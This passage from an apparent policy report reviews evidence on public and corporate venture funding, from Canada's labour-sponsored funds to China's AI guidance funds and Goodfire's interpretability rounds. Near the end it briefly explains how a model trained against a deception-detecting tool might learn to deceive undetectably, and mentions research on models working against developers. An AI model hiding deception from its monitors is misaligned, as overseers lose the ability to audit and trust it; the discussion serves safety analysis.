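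That comparison exaggerates the funds' advantage, because savers could claim the same deduction on other retirement investments. With the credit alone, a saver paid C$70 for C$100 of shares, a gain worth about 4.6 percent a year over eight years.

This was still enough to outbid private investors. Suppose a stake in a start-up will be worth C$10 million in eight years, and investors want a return of 10 percent a year. Ignoring fees, a private fund can pay up to C$4.7 million for the stake, while a labour-sponsored fund can pay up to C$6.7 million because taxpayers cover 30 percent of the price. High costs probably used up part of this advantage. *Mutual funds that invest in private equity* (2007) found that the funds' annual expenses averaged more than 4 percent of their assets and that their returns fell well short of industry benchmarks.

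The funds also had to invest quickly. Federal rules required them to place 60 percent of their money in eligible businesses within a year, and Ontario required 70 percent within two years. A fund that missed the target could face a 20 percent penalty tax. Most of the money arrived in the few months before the tax deadline, whether or not good companies were looking for investors. By the end of 1996 the industry's uninvested money, most of it in labour-sponsored funds, equalled about three years of Canadian venture investment. Working Ventures, the second-largest fund, had placed only 19 percent of its capital in eligible businesses, and it stopped raising money for two and a half years.

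A manager who must invest by a deadline has a reason to buy into weak companies or overpay for good ones. The average labour-sponsored fund also held 38 companies, compared with eight for a private partnership, so its managers had less time to advise each one. A public AI fund with an annual spending target could face similar pressure, especially if few safety companies are ready for investment.

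### Did Canada end up with more venture capital?

Cumming and MacIntosh asked how much venture investment Canada would have had without the subsidised funds. Many people assumed that the funds had added to investment because it rose after the programme began. Using data from 1977 to 2001, Cumming and MacIntosh estimated the supply of and demand for venture capital from economic growth, share prices, interest rates, the technology bubble and the number of new companies. They then tested whether, once a labour-fund law was in force, investment was higher or lower than these conditions predicted.

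Total venture investment was lower by about 400 investments, or C$1 billion, a year. The final version of the study, *Crowding out private equity* (2006), also concluded that the total pool of venture capital had shrunk. In the formula A = G − D + F, added investment (A) was negative, so each subsidised dollar displaced more than one private dollar.

This is possible because a subsidised bidder can raise prices even in deals it does not win. If it bids for ten companies and buys three, private investors may still have to pay more for the other seven. Pension funds that then expect lower returns may leave the market. Meanwhile, much of the subsidised money was held in government bonds and bank deposits.

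Because the method examines total investment, the result does not depend on whether the labour-sponsored funds picked good or bad companies. The timing of the laws is a bigger problem, because the federal government and seven provinces all introduced them between 1988 and 1994. Anything else that held back Canadian venture capital in those years could look like an effect of the programme. Cumming and MacIntosh also had only anecdotal evidence that low returns were keeping institutions away. Substantial displacement is likely given the study's evidence, but the claim that total investment fell depends heavily on the model.

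Cumming, Johan and MacIntosh (2016), in *A Drop in an Empty Pond*, found very similar crowding out in data up to 2011. Their study extends the result to another decade, but it is not an independent check, because two of the three had done the original study and they used similar equations.

The industry disputed the finding. Investment Executive, a Canadian trade newspaper, reported that an industry association had cited a study by Gilles Durufle in which labour-sponsored funds outperformed institutional venture funds over ten years. That would count against the claim that the labour-sponsored funds had poor managers, but not against crowding out, because subsidised bidding could have lowered the institutional funds' returns. In a parliamentary hearing transcribed by openparliament.ca, one questioner objected that people in the industry were describing a "dearth of investments" rather than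 an excess, but crowding out would also produce a shortage.

The tax credits cost about C$300 million a year by 2006, half of it federal, according to Investment Executive. Ontario and the federal government later invested through private fund managers instead, which ended the need to subsidise individual savers.

### Weaker companies or weaker investors?

Selection may have made ARPA-E and the small-business grants look better than they were, but it can also make a good public venture fund look bad. A fund that wants to avoid displacing private money should back companies that private investors narrowly turned down, and those companies will probably do somewhat worse than those the investors chose. Poor results count against the fund only if the same companies would have done better with private investors.

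Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2010), in *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, tried to tell these two explanations apart. They searched current and archived websites for every Canadian company that had venture backing between 1996 and 2004, and found 3,720, more than twice as many as a leading commercial database listed. Public investors in the study included the labour-sponsored funds, provincial funds and the Business Development Bank of Canada, a state-owned bank.

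| Investors | Companies | Successful exit | At least one Canadian patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private only | 1,208 | 12.3% | 13.7% |
| Public only | 1,784 | 7.3% | 11.7% |
| Both | 728 | 17.7% | 32.4% |

Companies with both public and private investors had the most exits, but they also had more investors, and promising companies attract more investors. Their advantage in exits disappeared once the researchers controlled for the number of investors. The gap between public-only and private-only companies remained after the researchers also controlled for industry and founding year. With the same controls, public-only companies had about a third fewer Canadian patents than private-only companies, but the two groups did not differ significantly in American patents.

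To separate selection from treatment, the researchers used provincial politics, which changed a company's investors but didn't depend on its quality. Companies in provinces with left-leaning governments had more public investors and fewer private ones. If these governments affected start-ups only by changing who invested in them, any difference in the start-ups' results would be a treatment effect.

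The disadvantage of public money was much larger under this method. It also appeared in survival and American patents, where the simpler comparison had found no significant difference. Brander and colleagues concluded that public investors probably gave companies less useful help, and that they mostly competed for companies that private investors would have funded anyway.

This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The equations controlled for year and industry but not for province, so the results may reflect other differences between left-leaning provinces and the rest, such as taxes, labour law or the local economy. The researchers warn against overstating the quality of the method.

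In the same data, displacement appears to have been partial. Under a left-leaning government, the average venture-backed company had 0.59 more public investors and 0.30 fewer private ones, or roughly one fewer private investor for every two additional public ones. The total number of investors rose significantly in high technology but not in other industries. These figures count investors, not dollars, and leave out companies that got no venture money. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the estimate that Canada's total pool shrank.

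### Small public stakes and large ones

The Canadian data did not include how much each investor had invested. Brander, Du and Hellmann (2010), in *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital*, had those amounts for many of the 21,852 companies in their international study, and assumed that investors contributed equally where the amounts were unknown. The companies came from 25 countries and had received their first venture money between 2000 and 2008. Only 9 percent had any public money, but the proportion ranged from about 1 percent in Norway to 52 percent in Canada, and was about 5 percent in the United States.

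The researchers counted a sale or stock-market listing as a success unless it was known to have brought in less than investors had put in. They estimated the chance of success with a probit model:

P(exit) = Φ(β × public-share group + controls)

Φ converts the sum in brackets into a probability between 0 and 1. The controls are country, industry, year of first investment, the investors' experience and the share of foreign money. The last column of the table applies each coefficient to a baseline 15.3 percent chance of success, the average for companies with only private money.

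| Public share of venture money | Companies | β | Chance of exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19,934 | 0 | 15% |
| Under half | 922 | 0.245 | 22% |
| Half or more, but not all | 450 | −0.162 | 12% |
| All | 546 | 0.073 (not significant) | 17% |

The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the public share g and obtained 3.555g − 11.5g² + 8.011g³. The curve peaks at a public share of about 19 percent, falls below the private-only level at about 45 percent and is lowest at about 76 percent.

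Brander and colleagues suggest that public and private investors complement each other until the public side becomes dominant. A state investor may want local jobs as well as profit, for instance, and a large stake gives it the power to insist on them. But a large public share could also be a result of a company's troubles, since private investors may stop investing in a failing company while a public fund keeps it alive. The researchers partly tested this by using only the first round of investment. The advantage of a small public stake remained, but the disadvantage of a large one fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. The benefit of a small stake is therefore the more reliable result.

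They also tried to remove selection by using the availability of public venture money in each country and year. A company that looks for investors when such money is plentiful is more likely to receive some, whatever its quality. The pattern held, but the coefficients became about 7 times as large for small stakes and 20 times as large for large ones. Effects that large are hard to believe, so the direction of the effects is more trustworthy than their size. The method also can't rule out that governments expand their funds when they expect start-ups to do well.

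### When private money is plentiful

The researchers called a country's market "hot" in any year when companies there raised more venture money than the country's average. They also separated government-owned funds, such as In-Q-Tel, from private funds that governments supported with tax credits or matching money. The table gives the coefficients for each group relative to private-only companies. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5 percent level.

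| | Public share under half | Half or more, but not all |
|---|---|---|
| Hot market | 0.210* | −0.260* |
| Cold market | 0.116* | −0.087 |
| Government-owned fund | 0.029 | −0.246 |
| Government-supported fund | 0.207* | −0.143 |

Large public stakes did significantly worse only in hot markets. One plausible reason is that good companies can then choose among many private investors, so a company that relies mainly on the state may be one that private investors rejected. Small public stakes did well in both kinds of market, so the result doesn't support keeping governments out of booms altogether.

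These contrasts are uncertain. The two coefficients for large stakes, −0.260 and −0.087, have wide margins of error, and the gap between them could be due to chance. The estimate for small stakes by government-owned funds is even less precise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.40, which includes the 0.207 found for supported funds. The study did not find a benefit from government-owned funds, but it also did not show that they do worse than supported funds.

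Government support does not guarantee that a fund is well designed. Canada's labour-sponsored funds are government-supported, yet they provide the best-known evidence of crowding out.

### What changed in the published version

Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015) published a revised study under the same title, with a different emphasis. They found that companies with both public and private investors raised more money than those with only private investors, and much more than those with only public investors. Markets with more public venture money also had more venture-backed companies and more money per company. The researchers concluded that public money mostly added to private money.

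They also changed their explanation for the better exits. In 2010, controlling for the amount invested reduced the coefficient for small public stakes by only about 30 percent, from 0.245 to 0.172, so the mix of investors may also have helped. In 2015, they attributed the better exits largely to the additional investment. The published abstract does not mention the 50 percent threshold, hot markets or government ownership, so a fund should treat those findings as suggestive.

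The market-wide evidence for crowding in is also open to question, because governments may be following the market. *Public Entrepreneurial Finance around the Globe* (Bai, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) examined 755 government programmes and found more of them in periods when private venture activity was higher. Public and private money may therefore rise together without either attracting the other. Public investors can still have a smaller share of hot markets, as the 2010 study found, if private investment grows faster.

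Later work has not settled the question. *The Performance of Publicly Managed Venture*, a study from the Dutch economic research bureau CPB, cites a 2016 review by Colombo and co-authors that described the overall evidence as mixed. This is unsurprising because the programmes differ so much. A tax credit that lets a fund outbid other investors is quite unlike a small public investment made on the same terms as private ones.

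### A boom with a neglected corner

AI as a whole is a hot market, but estimates by Watney and by Fist, Burga and Hwang imply that technical research on misuse and misalignment receives less than a thousandth of what companies were already spending on AI in 2023. Although neither estimate measures venture investment alone, the gap is so large that it would be misleading to describe both markets the same way.

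There is little reason for the state to take a large stake in an ordinary AI start-up, because private investors are likely to fund the good companies and the state would probably pay a high price for the rest. Safety tools are harder to classify, because the international study grouped markets by country, not by technology. A company that makes tools for auditing AI models may have few interested investors, as in a cold market, but still have to compete with rich AI developers for engineers and computing power.

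Like the Canadian funds, a safety fund could outbid private investors for the same safety companies if it accepted lower returns for the sake of public benefit. In-Q-Tel limits this risk by normally accepting the terms that private firms have negotiated. A safety fund could do the same whenever private investors were willing to pay for most of the round, which would also keep its own share below half, as Lerner recommends.

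If no private investor wants to take part, there is little private money to displace, and the fund could reasonably pay for the whole round. In the international study, companies with only public money had about as many exits as companies with only private money, but in the Canadian study they had far fewer. Exits are a poor measure of success for such a fund. If an AI developer bought a safety start-up at a profit and moved its engineers to capability work, the sale would count as a success in all of these studies.

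## China's government venture funds in AI

The Canadian and international studies covered start-ups of every kind, and most of their data predate the current AI boom. China offers a larger and more direct test because its national and local governments put about $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, hoping to speed up growth and make China a leader in AI.

### How the funds raise and place money

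In 2005 the central government introduced "government guidance funds" to draw private venture firms into industries that the state considered important. A government agency usually manages the fund and can veto its investments. The money comes from taxes, land sales, and state-owned companies and banks. According to 投中网's *LP周报丨220亿，今年最大地方国资基金落子北京* (2026), a weekly report on fundraising, one of Beijing's districts and nine companies owned by the city launched a fund of 22 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion) in June 2026.

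The funds became much more important after 2014, when a change to China's Budget Law made it harder for local governments to borrow and hand out subsidies. Officials' promotions still depended partly on economic growth, so many cities turned to buying shares. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026) found in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* that the state's share of venture deals rose to around 40 percent by the early 2020s. In *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, Chen (2026) describes a continuing debate over how such a large state role affects risk-taking and innovation.

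A Chinese government fund can buy shares in a company directly, but it more often puts money into other funds, whose managers choose the companies. Many local funds must also invest in their own area or in particular industries. As a result, several organisations with different aims shape how a national priority such as AI is funded before any start-up receives money.

### Tracing $184 billion to AI firms

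In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) combined two databases of investment deals with China's company register. They found 1,863 government funds with total capital of $912 billion for all industries. Because 73 percent of the money went through intermediate funds, they traced ownership through up to four layers and linked more than 90 percent of the money to companies that make products or provide services.

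Firms counted as AI firms if their business descriptions in the register contained terms such as "machine learning", "facial recognition", "big data", "robotics" or "automation". This produced a list of 1.4 million firms, of which 9,623 had received state venture money. The definition is loose, since it includes suppliers of factory robots, and the average firm on the list had produced less than one AI software product by 2023. The $184 billion is therefore an upper estimate of state investment in what most people would call AI companies.

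State funds were spread more evenly across the country than private ones. Private investors clustered in the rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces had almost none. Beraja and colleagues argue that the wider spread of state funds matters in China because restrictions on internal migration prevent some founders from moving to where the investors are. Spreading state funds this way would help less in a country where founders can move freely.

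### Weaker firms that grew faster

The researchers measured each firm's record by the number of AI software products it had made. The table shows how firms with each kind of investor differed from AI firms with no venture funding. The estimates in the last two rows also adjust for the firm's age and earlier software output.

| | State investors | Private investors |
|---|---|---|
| Software products before investment | +1.1 | +3.1 |
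| Total software products by 2023 | +6.3 | +14.4 |
| Growth in software output since investment | +507 points | +380 points |

State funds backed firms with weaker records, and those firms then grew faster in percentage terms than privately backed firms. But each added product is a larger percentage increase for a firm that starts with fewer. A firm that goes from one product to six grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from three to 14 grows by only 367 percent despite adding 11 products instead of five. Privately backed firms ended up with far more software in total.

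These results are evidence against the claim that officials wasted the money on hopeless firms. They are much weaker evidence that the funding improved firms' performance, because the study had no ranking of applicants or list of rejected firms. Product counts are also a poor measure of quality.

Cheng and colleagues found that, across all industries, state funds preferred older companies with more registered capital, perhaps because officials are wary of losing public money. A firm with a weak software record was therefore not necessarily young. An equally cautious safety fund could miss new firms, which gained the most from the US Energy Department's grant programme.

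Firms produced more software when their investor was based in their home region. By 2023, those with a hometown state investor had produced about 1.7 more software products than those with a state investor from elsewhere, although their earlier records were similar. Among firms with private investors, the hometown advantage was about 4.8 products. Local knowledge therefore seems to help both state and private investors. In AI safety, the equivalent might be knowing the small community of researchers personally.

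### Why private money followed

Of the 9,623 state-backed AI firms, 4,115 also raised private venture money. The state invested first in 71 percent of those founded after 2010. Beraja and colleagues interpret this as a sign that private investors value the state's choices, which would be a certification effect.

The order of investment alone cannot show that private investors learned from the state. It leaves out the 5,508 state-backed firms that never attracted a private fund. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), a study of China's AI industry, also warns that public money may push private investors into later rounds, where a start-up's real potential is easier to judge. If that happened here, private funds would invest after state funds even if they had learned nothing from them.

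Some details support the idea that government investment certifies a firm's quality to private investors. Firms that their hometown government had chosen and invested in directly were 21 percentage points more likely to raise private money later than firms that received money from governments elsewhere through another fund. The gap was 23 points for firms with weak software records and 14 for firms with strong ones, as one would expect if private investors rely on the state's judgement when they have little else to go on.

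Two different explanations could account for this pattern. Officials may have found good firms that private investors had overlooked, especially in provinces with few investors. Or a state shareholder may bring contracts, permits and other favours, so that private investors are investing in the firm for its connections. Weak firms would gain most under this explanation too, and officials have more reason to help a company they chose themselves.

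Beraja and colleagues doubt that local favouritism is the main cause, because among firms with weak records, private investors responded almost as strongly to direct investments by governments elsewhere. But this does not rule out favours from those other governments, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not identify the mechanism. A state shareholder's political connections could have improved a private investor's chance of an exit during this period. *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (Cong, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how the securities regulator reviewed every company that wanted to list on the stock market, and cites several studies suggesting that political connections influenced its decisions.

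Government favours probably explain at least part of the pattern. A researcher could test this by matching the investments with government purchasing records and checking whether state-backed firms that never won a public contract also grew quickly. The answer matters to other countries because their funds can hire people to look for overlooked firms, but should not be able to offer their companies easier permits or listings.

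Cheng and colleagues have better evidence on whether state investment attracts private money. Cities that had relied heavily on subsidies had to change most after the 2014 reform, so the researchers compared them with cities that had relied on subsidies less. In simplified form, they estimated

ln(expected deals) = city effect + year effect + β × ln(earlier subsidies) × After 2014 + controls

where β was about 0.38 for state deals and 0.35 for private ones. A city with 1 percent higher subsidies before the reform therefore had about 0.38 percent more state deals and 0.35 percent more private deals afterwards.

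This is hard to reconcile with large-scale crowding out of the kind that Cumming and MacIntosh reported in Canada. But β measures the effect of the whole reform, including the loss of subsidies, rather than state investment alone. It also measures the number of deals, not the amount invested. The evidence on innovation is mixed. The increase in patents granted disappeared once the researchers allowed for different trends in each province, but the increase in citation-weighted patents remained.

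### An experiment on fund managers

Firms also choose their investors, and the best firms have the most choice. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) reports a 2019 experiment on how the state's involvement affects the choice of investor. The participants were 688 Chinese fund managers, who raise money from large investors and then pick start-ups, so the study does not measure the preferences of start-ups themselves.

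Each manager rated 20 invented investors from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly varied the investors' traits, including their size, location and ties to government. Managers had a reason to answer honestly because the data company running the survey promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors. They were also told to assume that each investor wanted to work with them, so that their ratings would reflect their own preferences rather than their chances of being accepted.

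| Trait of the invented investor | Change in average rating |
|---|---|
| Any government tie | −0.11 |
| Tie to central government | −0.33 |
| Tie to provincial government | −0.11 |
| Tie to local government | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Has already invested at least 1 billion yuan in funds | +0.15 |
| Focuses on specific industries | −0.23 |

Managers' average dislike of government money was real but small, about a twentieth of the standard deviation of their ratings. Colonnelli and colleagues calculate that a typical manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid a government tie. That figure is rough because it comes from comparing the lower ratings managers gave government investors with the higher ratings they gave large investors.

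The dislike came entirely from privately owned managers, whose ratings fell by 0.17, and it was strongest among the best performers. Partly state-owned managers did not mind. In a 2021 follow-up survey, 361 managers most often complained about interference in investment decisions and most often cited support from local government as an advantage. That support may explain why managers did not object to local governments, which can help with permits and taxes.

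In a similar experiment, investors showed the opposite preference, rating a fund manager 0.65 points higher if it already had government backers. This was the largest effect of any trait the researchers tested. Investors may value a government partner's connections, while the manager has to put up with the interference.

### Who would apply to a safety fund

If the best firms avoid state money, a public fund will have a weaker pool to choose from, however good its judgement. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose 20 of 100 AI safety firms are excellent, and half of the excellent firms and 80 percent of the others would accept state money. The fund can then choose from 74 firms, of which ten, or about 14 percent, are excellent, down from 20 percent of all the firms.

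The experiment suggests a smaller shift than this, at least among fund managers. But even a modest preference can determine which investor a firm chooses when it has several offers, as strong firms usually do. Adverse selection could also explain part of the weaker record of China's state-backed AI firms. Similarly, the government tends to invest with weaker fund managers, and Colonnelli and colleagues suggest this may be partly because it cannot attract the best ones.

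This is awkward for a safety fund, because steering a company is a form of interference. In the experiment, a focus on specific industries put managers off about twice as much as an average government tie did. Most of these managers invested in many industries, so specialists in AI safety might not object to a safety mandate. But ordinary venture firms may be reluctant to take a government's safety money.

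A fund could reduce the problem by stating its conditions before a company accepts the money. Founders can plan for a fixed requirement, such as an independent safety test before the next funding round, more easily than for a minister's changing priorities. The experiment did not compare the two, but the managers complained about policy uncertainty and about interference after the investment, which suggests that the difference matters to them.

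### Funds that never invested

Many of China's government guidance funds fell short of their announced plans. Wei, Ang and Jia, in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, counted 1,849 funds by 2021, with a combined target of $1.52 trillion. Only 26 percent had raised their target amount, and only 34 percent had made any investment. The 34 percent figure may be too low, because the researchers used a commercial database that does not record every deal.

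The funds had trouble attracting strong partners. Local governments typically wanted private investors to contribute two or three times as much as the state, while restricting where the money could go. An executive at a leading venture firm told Wei and colleagues that the best firms could raise money without accepting such terms, so the funds tended to attract weaker ones. Colonnelli and colleagues' experiment would predict this adverse selection, although the best firms may avoid the funds more because they don't need the money than because they dislike the state.

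Another problem was turnover among officials. In 2016 the city of Guiyang, capital of the poor province of Guizhou, helped set up a fund for big-data companies that was expected to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan. The provincial leader who had championed the industry left in July 2017, and Wei and colleagues found no investment by the fund as of 2021. They believe new leaders prefer to launch their own funds rather than take responsibility for a predecessor's.

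Guizhou also had few suitable start-ups. Large technology companies stored data there because electricity was cheap and the climate was mild. But local businesses had little use for big-data services, so start-ups lacked customers despite political support.

### Did the state change what firms built?

Most of this evidence is about how much firms produced, not what kind of technology they chose. AI received 23 percent of the state funds' money and 21 percent of the private funds' money, and four of the top five industries by funding were the same for both. Cheng and colleagues also found a broadly similar mix of industries, though state funds put more into manufacturing. The state appears to have mostly added money to industries that private investors were already funding.

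But the state and private portfolios would also look alike if private investors had followed the state into its favoured industries. Industry categories are also too broad to show whether the state steered investment toward safer AI, since a company that audits AI models and one that makes them more capable could both count as software firms.

Government contracts offer clearer evidence of influence over products. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studied Chinese facial-recognition firms that worked for public security agencies. These contracts can give firms surveillance video to train their software. Some agencies had many more cameras than others, so the researchers could compare contracts that came with a lot of data with those that came with little.

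Their method, triple differences, is a more elaborate version of the one Kapstein and colleagues used for the Pentagon's catalogue. Both groups of firms had won contracts, so the comparison separates the effect of the data from the effect of the contract itself. Data-rich contracts led firms to develop substantially more commercial software.

In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) reported that these firms also made more software for the government. The data were useful for both purposes, so work for the police helped firms build products for private customers. In the researchers' economic model, a surveillance state's demand for AI can increase growth while distorting innovation and infringing on civil liberties. Unlike the distortion, which the model predicts, the increase in software was measured, and it is better evidence of steering than anything in the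 studies of state shareholdings.

A government that wanted safer AI could similarly give assurance firms access to confidential records of AI failures, or pay them to test systems that public agencies use. This would give firms a reason to build safety tools, which an extra shareholder could not do. The government would also need to make a serious commitment to buying those tools. For comparison, Chinese government bodies spend about $5.6 billion a year on AI.

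Firms reused police data easily, and similar reuse would also be a risk for such a scheme. Records of successful attacks on AI models would help a firm build better safeguards, but they could also help it build better attacks. The government could restrict reuse in the contract, but this would reduce the commercial benefit that made data-rich contracts so productive in China.

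## Corporate venture capital and the private market for interpretability tools

Contracts from China's police changed what AI firms built because the police had data to share and a use for the product. Large companies that invest in start-ups can offer similar help, and they usually want more than a financial return. They are the closest private counterpart to a state that buys shares to influence technology.

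### How a corporate venture unit works

A company that wants to invest in start-ups regularly can set up a venture unit, a subsidiary that buys minority stakes on its behalf. General Motors created GM Ventures in 2010 and has used it to invest in dozens of start-ups with car-related technology, according to *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* (2016). The paper estimates that corporate units supply about 20 percent of venture investment.

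An ordinary venture fund normally has to close after ten years, and its managers keep about a fifth of the profits. Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian (2014), in *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation*, explain that a corporate venture unit has no fixed closing date and can ask its parent for more money. Its managers typically earn a salary and a bonus tied to the parent's results. In a survey from 2000, 68 percent of units gave managers no share of the profits. The unit looks for technology that could help the parent's business, and the parent may let the start-up use its factories, distribution channels or brand.

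Like a corporate venture unit, a public fund has salaried staff, a single source of money and a goal besides profit. But General Motors can put a start-up's invention in its own cars, while a safety fund mostly has to persuade other people to use what it paid for.

### What parent companies learn

A 2005 study by the management scholars Gary Dushnitsky and Michael Lenox followed a large group of public companies over 20 years and found that their patenting rose after their venture investment increased. Chemmanur and colleagues cite this study and a 2006 study by the same pair as evidence that companies with venture units become more innovative and more valuable.

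Some of the improvement that Dushnitsky and Lenox found could be ordinary recovery after a bad period. *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* (Ma, 2020) found that companies tended to open venture units after their own innovation had deteriorated. A company that normally files 100 patents a year but files 70 in a bad year will probably file more than 70 the next year, with or without a venture unit.

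Ma's other results make it likely that parents do learn something. Parents chose start-ups that worked on similar technology but drew on different knowledge, then used what the start-ups had developed. In the dissertation behind the article, Ma found that parents also hired inventors who could use the new knowledge. Failed start-ups can be useful too. In *From Failure to Innovation*, Zhang (2025) found that parents were more likely to cite a failed start-up's patents when those patents covered technology new to the parent.

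Companies closed their venture units once their own innovation recovered, typically after about four years. This undercuts the idea that corporate investors are especially patient, since start-ups usually take seven to ten years to mature. An AI developer could likewise lose interest in an interpretability start-up once its own researchers had caught up.

### Do corporate investors make start-ups more inventive?

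Chemmanur and colleagues compared 462 firms that had at least one corporate venture investor with 1,667 that had only ordinary venture investors. All went public between 1980 and 2004. Around the time of listing, the firms with a corporate investor averaged four patents a year, and the others averaged 1.6. The table shows the advantage that remained after the researchers controlled for characteristics such as size, age, profitability and research spending.

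| Period | Patents | Citations per patent |
|---|---|---|
| Three years before listing | +26.9% | +17.6% |
| Year of listing and the next three | +44.9% | +13.2% |

Much of the raw gap therefore seems to reflect the kinds of firm that companies invest in, although the method also gives less weight to the few firms with huge numbers of patents. Matching each firm with a similar one produced nearly the same estimates, about 25 percent before listing and 45 percent after.

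Firms that go public are unusually successful, so the researchers also ran a difference-in-differences analysis on venture-backed firms in general. Firms whose first round came from a corporate investor had about as many patents at that point as those first funded by an ordinary venture fund, but the corporate-backed firms patented more over the next five years. The same pattern appeared among firms that later failed.

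This is fairly good evidence that corporate investors help, but they may instead be picking start-ups that would have succeeded anyway. Engineers at a car company, for example, may recognise that a battery start-up is close to a breakthrough. Chemmanur and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out this kind of selection effect.

They found two likely reasons for the advantage. Start-ups were more inventive when their technology was close to the parent company's industry, and corporate investors waited longer before giving up on a struggling firm. A public fund could be as patient fairly easily, but to match the expertise it would need close ties to people who build or test AI models, such as those at a government testing laboratory. Patent counts can't show whether an investor changed the direction of a start-up's work or just helped it do more of what it had planned.

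### When the investor is also a customer or a rival

A corporate investor can profit in ways that hurt the start-up. Its managers' bonuses depend on the parent company's results, so they may gain more from passing a start-up's ideas to the parent than from helping the start-up grow. Chemmanur and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Thomas Hellmann in which founders who might compete with the parent take money from ordinary venture firms instead. Huang and Madhavan (2020), in *Dumb money or smart money*, combined the results of earlier studies and concluded that corporate money has drawbacks for the start-up.

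A venture fund's corporate parent may also affect who else can use a start-up's technology. *Corporate venture capitalists and the sale of patents by high-tech startups* reports that start-ups with corporate investors are less likely to sell their patents than those with only ordinary venture investors. The parent may be helping the start-up use its inventions, or it may want to keep them from competitors.

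These conflicts could be severe in interpretability, because the start-up needs access to the inside of its customers' models. An AI developer may hesitate to give that access to a company partly owned by a rival. An investor that is also a customer may want tools built around its own models, and it has a reason to prefer that the start-up report embarrassing findings privately.

### Goodfire's first $207 million

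Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, shows how quickly private investors can fund interpretability when they expect a market. Its early backers included the Anthology Fund, which Menlo Ventures runs with the AI developer Anthropic. The dates and sums below come from Founder Lodge's *Goodfire* and the company's announcements.

| Date | Amount raised | Investors include |
|---|---|---|
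| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed, the Anthology Fund |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures (lead), Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital |
| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital (lead), Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures, Juniper Ventures, Eric Schmidt |

Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* describes the April 2025 deal as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* puts Anthropic's contribution at $1 million and attributes it to the Anthology Fund. If that figure is right, Anthropic supplied 2 percent of the $50 million round. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a strategic reason for the investment, calling interpretability "among the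 best bets" for turning black-box models into systems that people can understand and steer.

Such a small stake probably gave Anthropic little control, and it did not deter OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their company's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI considered paying at least four times the $1.25 billion at which investors had valued Goodfire in February. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it believed it could be more valuable in other ways.

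OpenAI still agreed to work with Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire therefore did not create the barrier that the theory of corporate investment might predict. If OpenAI had owned Goodfire outright, the obstacle would have been much greater, because other developers would have had to show their models to a direct competitor.

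Two of the other organisations, which have different business models, also make tools for examining AI systems. Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers' intentions, offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, makes Docent, which helps people analyse how AI agents behave.

### What Goodfire's customers want

Goodfire sells a platform for studying, changing and monitoring models. Its customers and partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire's announcement of the $150 million round, reports that the company used interpretability in training to halve the rate at which a language model made things up. It also reports that Goodfire found a new class of biological markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model built by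 another company, Prima Mente.

Glein, Tu and Sirenko, of the venture firm DFJ Growth, saw similar attractions in the Alzheimer's work and in efficient tuning of models for financial services. A newer product, Silico, plans and runs experiments to help AI teams find out why a model made an unexpected prediction, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*.

Most of this work makes a customer's model more accurate or extracts knowledge from it. Some of it also makes the model safer, since a medical model that invents fewer facts will mislead fewer doctors. But developers already have a commercial reason to reduce such errors. Goodfire has not published its revenue by type of customer, so its advertising may not reflect its sales. Even so, demand for better models appears to have supported the company more than demand for protection against catastrophic risks.

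OpenAI's interest is evidence that safety can sell too, at least after an expensive failure. Goodfire's researchers are there to monitor training runs, find faults in them and help with alignment. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. OpenAI gets information it can use to prevent its own accidents, and outsiders will learn what Goodfire publishes.

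Selling interpretability tools for training could also make them less useful for auditing. Suppose a developer uses a tool to detect signs of deception inside a model, then rewards the model in training whenever the tool finds none. The model might become honest, or it might learn to deceive in ways the tool misses. An auditor who later used the same tool would find no signs of deception in either case. Goodfire argues that interpretability can give developers more precise control over what a model learns, and that may well be true. Before investing in such a tool, a safety fund should ask for tests on deceptive models that the tool's makers did not help train.

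### Investors and donors who care about safety

Juniper Ventures, one of a few private funds that specialise in AI safety companies, joined Goodfire's $150 million round alongside general investors and Salesforce's venture unit. A start-up that appeals to all of these investors has little need for a public fund's money.

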